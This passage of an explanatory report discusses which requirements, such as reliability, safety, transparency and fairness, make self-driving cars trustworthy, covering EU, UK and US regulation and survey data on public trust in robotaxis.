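| Privacy and data governance | 6 | The maker protects data about passengers and passers-by | None |
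| Transparency | 5 | Engineers can trace a decision, and users can understand it | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 10 | The car detects all pedestrians equally well | None |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 8 | The maker considers the effects on jobs and the environment | None |
| Accountability | 8 | Outside auditors can examine the system | Public disclosure, in part |

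Reliability and safety fall under one of the seven requirements, and transparency falls under another. Together, these two requirements have 27 of the 70 criteria. Leveson's examples are a good reason to check reliability and safety separately, even though they are grouped together.

Fernández Llorca and Gómez use "trustworthy" as the name of a framework for increasing the benefits of AI and reducing its risks, and they warn readers not to take the word literally. Some of the seven requirements therefore have little to do with trust in the ordinary sense. For example, a passenger can trust a robotaxi to drive her home and still object that it puts taxi drivers out of work.

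### What the three leave out

Under the first requirement, robotaxi passengers should still choose the destination and be able to stop the car, even though they do not steer. People outside also have some control over the car, and designers can't give everyone more control at once. A pedestrian who knows that a self-driving car will always stop can step out in front of it, and if many people do this, the passengers will hardly move.

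Privacy is also a problem because the cars' cameras film passing pedestrians, who, unlike passengers, can't agree to the use of their data. Fernández Llorca and Gómez suggest processing such images immediately or removing whatever identifies people. Either solution can conflict with other requirements, since investigators may need the recording to explain a crash, and blurring faces might hide signs that a pedestrian has seen the car.

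Fairness mostly means equal protection. The Joint Research Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) recommends that cars keep all road users equally safe, even if they must behave differently around different people. For example, a car might leave more room for a child than for an adult.

Accountability includes independent audits, but nobody has settled how much a company must show auditors and how much it can withhold as trade secrets. Someone injured by a self-driving car would need much the same expertise as an auditor to prove a claim. Fernández Llorca and Gómez point out that claims would be easier for victims if the manufacturer had to prove that its car was not to blame. They expect driverless cars to eliminate more jobs than they create, but say that predictions of the wider social effects rest on uncertain assumptions.

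### What the experts did and did not rank

Fernández Llorca (2025) and 11 co-authors examined cybersecurity, transparency, robustness and fairness more closely. They began with an online workshop of 21 academics in March 2022. A smaller group of experts then reviewed the research in each area.

Neither stage produced a ranking of the requirements, and the study describes no questionnaire or vote. Kriston, Hamon and colleagues (2023) report in *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles* that the organisers chose the main research questions before the workshop. The focus on fairness therefore doesn't show that the academics thought fairness was more important than privacy or accountability, which the study largely left out.

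The 2021 report comes closer to a ranking. It sorts the 70 criteria into those that are critical in the short term, important in the medium term, or likely to matter in the long term, based on its two authors' own qualitative judgement. Later work that starts from the report can't count as independent support for it. Connected Automated Driving's *Methodology for trustworthy AI in CCAM* (2023) describes one example, the method used by the EU project AI4CCAM.

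Fairness is arguably among the least developed requirements. Preliminary studies found that pedestrian detection software performed differently depending on people's age, sex or skin tone. Developers often can't check for this because their image collections lack the necessary labels. Standard test dummies also don't represent different social groups. Kriston and colleagues conclude that there is not enough data to assess how fair self-driving cars are, or how unfairness affects safety.

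Robustness and transparency also have gaps, which regulators would face even if their list of requirements were short. Fernández Llorca and colleagues show that moving a person's recorded path by less than 5 centimetres can make prediction software wrongly forecast a collision. They also say it is unclear how a regulator would set a minimum standard for explanations, because a crash investigator needs much more technical detail than a passenger.

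### What people in Singapore asked for

Ho and Goh, in *Trustworthiness of AI for autonomous vehicles*, held focus groups with 56 members of the public and nine academics and technology developers. The public wanted a car's AI to have five qualities: functionality, reliability, helpfulness, controllability and explainability. Worries about safety shaped these qualities, though safety was not listed separately. For example, people wanted the car to call for medical help in an emergency and to write an accident report that could help settle who was liable.

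The experts expected riders to care most about controllability, reliability and explainability. One developer added human-likeness. Software can easily brake hard or change lanes abruptly, but the developer thought people would trust it less if it drove in ways a careful human would not.

Control has more support from research on what people want than any other possible addition to reliability, safety and transparency. It predicted trust in Choi and Ji's model, and fear of losing it ranked fifth in Kaufman and colleagues' survey. But giving people control does not always make a car safer. The Singapore participants wanted to be involved when an accident was imminent, but that is when a passenger who has been reading has the least time to work out what is happening. A button that makes the car stop at the next safe place would partly meet this wish with much less risk.

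The participants also looked for ability, good intentions and integrity in developers, policymakers and the media, which fits Hengstler and colleagues' case studies of firms. They wanted developers and policymakers to keep the public informed and listen to feedback. In *Challenges for trustworthy autonomous vehicles*, Hoppe (2024) similarly treats lack of trust as a communication problem, and argues that companies should help people make an informed choice instead of persuading them to accept a black box.

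Focus groups are good at revealing qualities researchers might not have thought to ask about. They can't measure how much each quality affects trust, so the Singapore research doesn't show whether control matters more than safety.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has detailed rules for high-risk AI on risk management, data, transparency, human oversight and accuracy, but they do not apply directly to self-driving cars. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, keeps vehicles in a group of products to which only a few of the Act's articles apply. Bird & Bird's *Impact of the EU's AI Act proposal on automated and autonomous vehicles* explained before the Act passed that the other requirements can affect cars through the separate rules for approving vehicles. The Commission must take those requirements into account when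 it writes new vehicle rules.

The amended Act does not impose high-risk obligations on vehicles by itself, so when they begin depends on when the Commission changes the vehicle rules. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, written for the transport industry, lists August 2028 as the start date for vehicle safety components, which readers could mistake for the date when the obligations automatically apply to vehicles.

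The Act's definition of a safety component will affect which parts of a car any such rules cover. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a component qualifies if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would put people or property at risk. For example, AI that helps a gas appliance burn fuel efficiently qualifies if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide.

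The European Commission uses "failure" more broadly than Leveson does. Its definition includes misclassification that leads to a hazardous decision, so software that mistakes a ramp closure sign for a parked trailer has failed, even if every part worked as specified. A legal test based on failure can therefore cover some of the dangers that Leveson says reliability engineering misses.

The EU's newer vehicle rules, such as the 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, set requirements that apply across a wide range of driving conditions, whereas older rules relied on a few fixed tests. The newer rules also let authorities retest cars that are already on sale and require manufacturers to monitor their cars in service and report what they find. The UN rules of June 2026 contain a similar duty to monitor and report.

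Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that they make the roads as a whole safer. The Act also requires a company to be responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and a person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for what the car does while it drives itself. A company commits an offence if it withholds safety information from the authorities or gives them false information, which is what Cruise was accused of in California. The Act also restricts marketing that could make drivers think a car can drive itself when it can't. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

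The United States has no equivalent federal approval before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and NHTSA relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls to find problems afterwards. Many of those standards were written for vehicles with a human driver. In September 2025 NHTSA announced plans to adapt several of them, including rules on windscreen wipers and lights, to vehicles without manual controls. States such as California decide separately whether a company may run driverless cars on their roads.

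### Can a strength make up for a weakness?

Fernández Llorca and Gómez accept that some requirements will conflict. For instance, making a model easier to explain may make it less accurate. They want companies to acknowledge such trade-offs openly and assess the ethical risks, but this doesn't settle how far one requirement may be compromised to meet another.

Suppose that a regulator scores two cars from 0 to 100. All the numbers are invented.

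| Requirement | Weight | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 40% | 95 | 75 |
| Reliability | 20% | 90 | 70 |
| Transparency | 20% | 85 | 70 |
| Equal protection of road users | 20% | 30 | 65 |
| **Weighted average** | | **79** | **71** |
| **Lowest score** | | **30** | **65** |

Car A has the higher weighted average. If each car must instead score at least 60 on every requirement, Car B passes and Car A fails. The regulator could change the weights, but if the other three kept their proportions, Car B would have the higher average only once equal protection made up about 35% of the total.

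If Car A scores only 30 because it often fails to detect children, its excellent explanations do not protect them. Similarly, according to an expert report for the Commission, which Fernández Llorca and colleagues summarise, using self-driving cars would be unethical if any group of road users faced more risk than before, even if the cars reduced harm overall.

This rule does not require every group to be equally safe. Suppose a car reduces the risk to adults by 80% and the risk to children by 20%. It meets the expert report's minimum because both groups are safer than with human drivers. It would fail a test of equal safety, but banning it would leave children in more danger. The expert report's rule is therefore the better condition for allowing a car on the road, though equal safety is a better goal for improving it.

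A minimum safety standard can also be too high. The Joint Research Centre argues that even small improvements over human drivers could save many lives, so waiting for a nearly perfect car could lead to avoidable deaths. A regulator who refuses a car that is 10% safer than human drivers has to weigh the injuries it would have prevented against the chance of a better car later.

Vehicle approval mostly works by minimum rules, so good brakes don't make up for illegal headlights. The EU can exempt new technology from some requirements, but only if this does not compromise road safety. Britain's second aim is closer to an average, and on its own it would allow cyclists to face more danger if everyone else's safety improved enough.

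### A short list or a long one

A short list is easier to test. Reliability and safety can at least be expressed as rates, such as breakdowns or injuries per million miles, but the seven requirements also include an effect on democracy, which can't. A long list also makes a minimum rule much harder to satisfy. Suppose a car has a 95% chance of meeting each requirement and the chances are independent. It will meet all three requirements 86% of the time and all seven 70% of the time. If each of the 70 criteria had its own minimum, the car would pass less than 3% of the time.

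A long list has the opposite effect if the scores for each requirement are averaged. With equal weights, safety counts for a third of the overall score on a list of three requirements and a seventh on a list of seven, so a dangerous car could more easily offset its low safety score with good privacy and low emissions.

But the choice of items for the short list still has to be justified. An article for the World Economic Forum that promotes the testing company DEKRA ends with a different three: reliability, transparency and accountability. It treats safety as part of the wider problem, and its emphasis on accountability suits a company that sells independent testing. The choice can affect what regulators find. A regulator who had checked only how well Cruise's cars drove would have missed the false report that led to a criminal fine.

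How many requirements a trustworthy car must meet also depends on who is deciding whether to trust it. A passenger wants to arrive unharmed and on time, so she mostly needs reliability and safety, plus some control over the trip. A pedestrian did not choose to use the car and has more reason to care about equal protection and privacy. A city deciding whether to allow thousands of robotaxis also has jobs and congestion to consider, even if every car drives perfectly.

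## Does public trust follow the safety record?

Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but most Americans think driverless cars in general are less safe than cars driven by people. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025), a September survey of 1,164 American adults, 70% said "a car driven by an average person" is currently safer to ride in, while 7% chose "a driverless car".

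The 13% who chose "not sure" gave a defensible answer, because "a driverless car" could belong to any company and outsiders can calculate a crash rate only for Waymo's. Opinion about pedestrian safety was similar in the same survey, with 68% saying a human-driven car was safer to meet at a crossing and 9% saying a driverless one was, although Waymo's cars also have far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians.

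Polls from 2026 show similar unease. The table includes surveys from Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) and Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* (2026), and a University of Southern California survey reported in MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). It also includes a poll for the Greater London Authority, *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), and an international comparison from Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro's *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

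| Survey | When and whom | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026, 5,119 US adults | Comfort riding in a driverless car | 71% not too or not at all comfortable |
| Batur and Pendyala | February–March 2026, 8,567 US adults | Comfort riding alone in one | 25% comfortable |
| MyNewsLA | February–May 2026, 1,280 Los Angeles County residents | Safety from crashes | 9% consider them safe |
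| GLA | June 2026, 1,053 Londoners | Support for robotaxis in London "in principle" | 29% support, 42% oppose |
| Bautista and colleagues | Late 2022 to early 2026, about 42,000 adults in 29 countries | Comfort being transported in one, from 0 to 10 | 57% uncomfortable (0 to 3) |

In November 2026, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* reported that 73% of Britons were uneasy about driverless cars, the highest share of any country in the study. But Bautista and colleagues found that differences between countries accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in individuals' attitudes to AI and driverless cars.

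### Trust while the miles grew

AAA, the American motoring organisation, has asked drivers about self-driving cars for a decade. The figures here come from Fortune (2017), Hawkins's *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*, Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* and Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*.

| AAA survey | Afraid of riding in a self-driving car |
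|---|---|
| 2016 | 78% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2025 | About 60% |

Fear of self-driving cars has fallen since 2016, but it fell before driverless cars had much of a record. Waymo completed its first million miles with nobody at the wheel in early 2023 and had passed 56 million by early 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share of people who said they would trust a self-driving car fell from 15% to 13%, according to Kelley Blue Book.

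Small changes between AAA's surveys are weak evidence that trust has changed. The 2025 survey had 888 respondents and a margin of error of 4.4 points. Trust rose from 9% to 13% that year, but chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 4 points if the previous survey was about as large. AAA's published wording also varies, from "too afraid to ride" in 2018 to "afraid" in 2023, when about a quarter of people said they were unsure.

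A second series shows a similar pattern. The market research firm JD Power combines seven measures of comfort and purchase intent into an index from 0 to 100. The index fell from 42 in 2021 to 37 in 2023, according to JD Power's *Stakes are High and Consumer Confidence is Fragile for Automated Vehicles* (2023). It was 39 in both 2024 and April 2026, according to the firm's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), even though Waymo's total mileage more than tripled in between. The share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58%, but their confidence did not rise with it.

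AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports the most careful of these series. Each year, about 2,000 drivers watched a video explaining the levels of automation, then said how much they would trust each level "in avoiding a crash". From 2019 to 2025, trust in Levels 4 and 5 fell, as did comfort with a fully automated robotaxi, while trust in Level 2 rose.

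The survey also included 316 drivers who answered at both the start and the end of this period. The share who said they would be most comfortable with Level 4 or 5 fell from about 34% to 25%. Of those who first chose Level 5, 57% later chose a lower level, but that figure alone overstates the shift, because people at the top of a scale can only move down and nearly half of those who first chose Level 0 moved up. These drivers are not a representative sample, but as a group they became less keen on high levels of automation.

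Trust in driver assistance grew while trust in driverless cars fell, even though the public evidence of safety is weaker for driver assistance. Familiarity could explain this better than crash data, because most newer cars have Level 2 driver-assistance features. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety suggests that news coverage of robotaxis passing school buses and making illegal turns has reduced trust in the higher levels of automation, but it did not test this.

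Some survey results point the other way. In YouGov's 2025 survey, 35% of Americans thought driverless cars had become safer over five years and 22% thought they had become less safe, so some people had noticed an improvement without concluding that the cars were safer than a human driver. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reported in October that Americans may be warming to the cars. That month, *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (YouGov, 2026) found that more Americans were considering Waymo while their impression of it was getting worse. Both could happen if people use a service because it is convenient.

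### After a publicised crash

The clearest before-and-after figures come from AAA surveys, which found that 63% of drivers were afraid of self-driving cars in late 2017 and 73% in April 2018, after several publicised crashes, including one in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Each survey covered about 1,000 people, so chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 4 points, and the rise was probably real.

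Whether the crashes caused the rise in fear is less certain. Fear had dropped by 15 points during 2017 with no event to explain it, so the survey results can change that much for other reasons, possibly including changes in the survey question. Even after the crashes, fewer people were afraid than at the start of 2017. No single crash explains the larger rise from 55% to 68% either. AAA published the 68% figure in March 2023, seven months before a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

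Trust did not fall in national surveys after the Cruise crash. JD Power published its low of 37 two days after the crash, but it had collected the answers before the crash, and its next figure was higher. In AAA's surveys, 9% of drivers trusted self-driving cars both before the crash and in the following year. People who already distrusted the cars may have had little trust left to lose. Annual surveys would also miss a fall that lasted a few weeks, and in simulator experiments, trust in the cars has recovered much faster than that.

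A better test would be to poll the same people every month, both in the city where a crash happens and in a similar city elsewhere. If trust fell from 40% to 30% in the first city and from 38% to 35% in the second (invented numbers), the local effect of the crash would be about 7 points, because trust would probably have fallen about 3 points in the first city anyway.

### People who have ridden in one

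People who have ridden in self-driving cars are far more positive about them than people who have not. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, 72% of riders would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of non-riders. Pew Research Center found that 40% of riders and 5% of non-riders would be extremely or very comfortable.

But riders chose to ride, and they also differ from other people in education and age. Batur and Pendyala found that 18.1% of people with graduate degrees had ridden in a self-driving car, compared with 3.1% of those with some college education. Among people aged 25 to 44, 12.8% had ridden in one, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 or over. Graduates and younger adults were also more comfortable with the cars.

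These figures imply that self-selection could explain the whole gap between riders and non-riders if comfortable people were about eight times as likely as uncomfortable people to take a ride. This estimate assumes that a ride never changes anyone's mind. About 7% of adults have ridden, so comfortable riders make up 0.07 × 0.72 ≈ 5% of all adults, and comfortable non-riders make up 0.93 × 0.21 ≈ 19.5%. About one in five comfortable people has therefore ridden (5 ÷ 24.5), compared with 2.6% of uncomfortable people. That ratio is large but not absurd, since a nervous person has little reason to book a robotaxi.

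In JD Power's 2024 robotaxi study, confidence was 76% among riders, according to ITS Digest's *Most Consumers Have Positive Experience with Robotaxis*. JD Power put it at 20% among the general population without that experience, and 34% among people who lived in cities with robotaxis but had not ridden in one. Seeing the cars every day may explain some of this last group's higher confidence, especially since the keenest residents had presumably already taken a ride and so were not in the group. However, companies choose where to launch, and residents of those cities may have liked new technology to begin with. Exposure is also not enough on its own, because Los Angeles County residents rated driverless cars as less safe from crashes than any other way of getting around.

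Researchers could settle the question by giving vouchers for free rides to people chosen at random. As an invented example, suppose 40% of the vouchers are used, and 31% of the people who received one are comfortable with the cars, compared with 25% of those who didn't. The 31% has to include people who ignored their voucher, because those who choose to ride may already be more comfortable with the cars. If the voucher affects only people who use it, the 6-point difference comes from 40% of the group, so a ride made about 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15% of those who took one comfortable. An experiment like this would be cheap for a robotaxi company.

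Experience probably explains some of the gap. In other research, good rides gradually raise trust, even though a few calm rides are almost no evidence of a fleet's injury rate.

### What people give as reasons

Worries about reliability and safety come up in nearly every poll, but their ranking depends on how pollsters ask the question. For example, Londoners could choose up to three main concerns about robotaxis, while Americans in YouGov's survey could choose any number of disadvantages of a driverless taxi compared with one with a driver.

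| Reason | Londoners, up to three | Americans, any number |
|---|---|---|
| Handling unexpected situations | 48% | 59% |
| Technical failure | 39% | 65% |
| Job losses | 25% | 60% |
| Privacy | 7% | 12% |

Job losses fall well behind the other two leading worries when people can name only three concerns, but almost draw level when people can name as many as they like. This may be why British results seem to conflict. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reported in November that Britons feared job losses most, but in the London poll job losses came sixth, also behind road danger, the absence of a driver and the technology being new. London may also differ from the rest of Britain.

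Better reliability, safety or transparency would not answer people's fears about jobs. A car that never breaks down or injures anyone threatens more taxi drivers' jobs than a car that does. Bautista and colleagues found that about 60% of adults across 29 countries, and 68% in the United States, worried that AI and other machines would take over many human jobs within ten years. A person with this worry can trust the car completely and still vote to keep it out of the city. Job fears are therefore better evidence about public support for robotaxis than about trust in them.

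The question format also affects the results on privacy. Only 7% of Londoners listed privacy as a main concern, but when asked directly, just 17% said they would trust robotaxi companies with their personal data. People can distrust a company on some point without that being why they are reluctant to use its cars.

Neither list offered a reason about transparency, such as not understanding what the car is doing or suspecting that the company hides its crashes, so these polls cannot show whether transparency matters less than reliability and safety. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher who worked with JD Power, argues that the cars need "transparent performance data" and clear accountability as well as better engineering. The stalled index is consistent with his view, but it would also have stalled if people never looked at such data.

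People's fears also depend on the trip. A study of a Swedish suburb treats trust as part of local everyday life, which suggests that a single national figure for "trust in driverless cars" is too crude. American survey results support this. JD Power found that 54% of people had high trust in a self-driving car to pick up food, but only 31% to transport children. In Los Angeles County, 23% considered driverless taxis safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber or Lyft, and the difference was wider among women (21% and 13%). A woman going home late may reasonably choose a robotaxi because it has no driver, even if she thinks it is more likely to crash.

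### Is the public stricter with machines?

Some people argue that the public holds self-driving cars to a stricter standard than human drivers, and that more people die as a result. Suppose human drivers injure 1,000 people a year on trips that robotaxis could take over, and robotaxis would injure 500. If a city waits four years for cars that would injure only 200, 2,000 more people are injured in the meantime. If the early cars would never have improved, waiting prevents 300 injuries a year afterwards, which takes almost seven years to offset the 2,000. If the early cars would have improved just as fast while in service, waiting never offsets those injuries.

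The polls are weaker evidence than they seem that people hold self-driving cars to a stricter standard than human drivers. Most Americans think a driverless car is more dangerous than an average driver. Someone who believes this and refuses to ride may be wrong about the facts but is applying the same standard to both. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found in November 2026 that most Londoners were uncomfortable with the cars but tended to think they would one day be as safe as human-driven ones. This is also consistent with a single standard that they think the cars have yet to meet. To test for a double standard, a pollster would have to tell people that a human driver and a machine have identical safety records and then ask which they would accept.

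Even a stricter standard would not by itself justify rejecting Waymo on the streets where it has a safety record. An 82% reduction in injury crashes means that human drivers have about 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile, so Waymo would pass even if the public demanded a car five times as safe as a human driver. The dispute over the standard matters more for a newcomer whose cars are only 10% safer than human drivers.

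The main defence of a stricter standard is that companies impose the risk on people who did not choose it. A mountaineer accepts dangers that she would not tolerate from a factory next door. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones, though later researchers disputed the figure. A cyclist gets neither a ride nor any profit from the robotaxi that passes her, so on this view she can ask for more than average care.

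Human drivers also endanger cyclists who never agreed to it, so lack of consent alone cannot justify treating machines differently. A better argument is that the risk from self-driving cars may not be reciprocal. Most adults both drive and walk, so they impose roughly the same risk on each other that they bear, whereas a company's shareholders may live far from the streets its cars use. A software flaw can also affect every car in a fleet at once, which no single bad driver can do. Waymo, for example, had to recall more than 3,000 vehicles because of how they behaved around school buses. Both points are good reasons for a regulator to want a margin of safety before a large launch, but weaker reasons to keep out a fleet that has already shown one.

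YouGov's survey, however, suggests that passengers feel the change more than pedestrians do. Since passengers choose to get in, imposed risk does not seem to explain how people feel about the cars.

| Would feel very or somewhat safe as | With human drivers | With driverless cars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passenger | 80% | 25% | −55 points |
| A driver in the city | 70% | 27% | −43 points |
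| A pedestrian in the city | 64% | 23% | −41 points |

Passengers' sense of safety falls most, perhaps because they have to give up control to a machine. The argument about imposed risk fits better with people's views on who should decide. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, three in four Americans wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport, and people who had ridden in a self-driving car were just as likely to want this as people who had not. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, similarly reported that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. A better crash record might persuade these people to ride, but it would not give them a say in whether the cars operate on their street.
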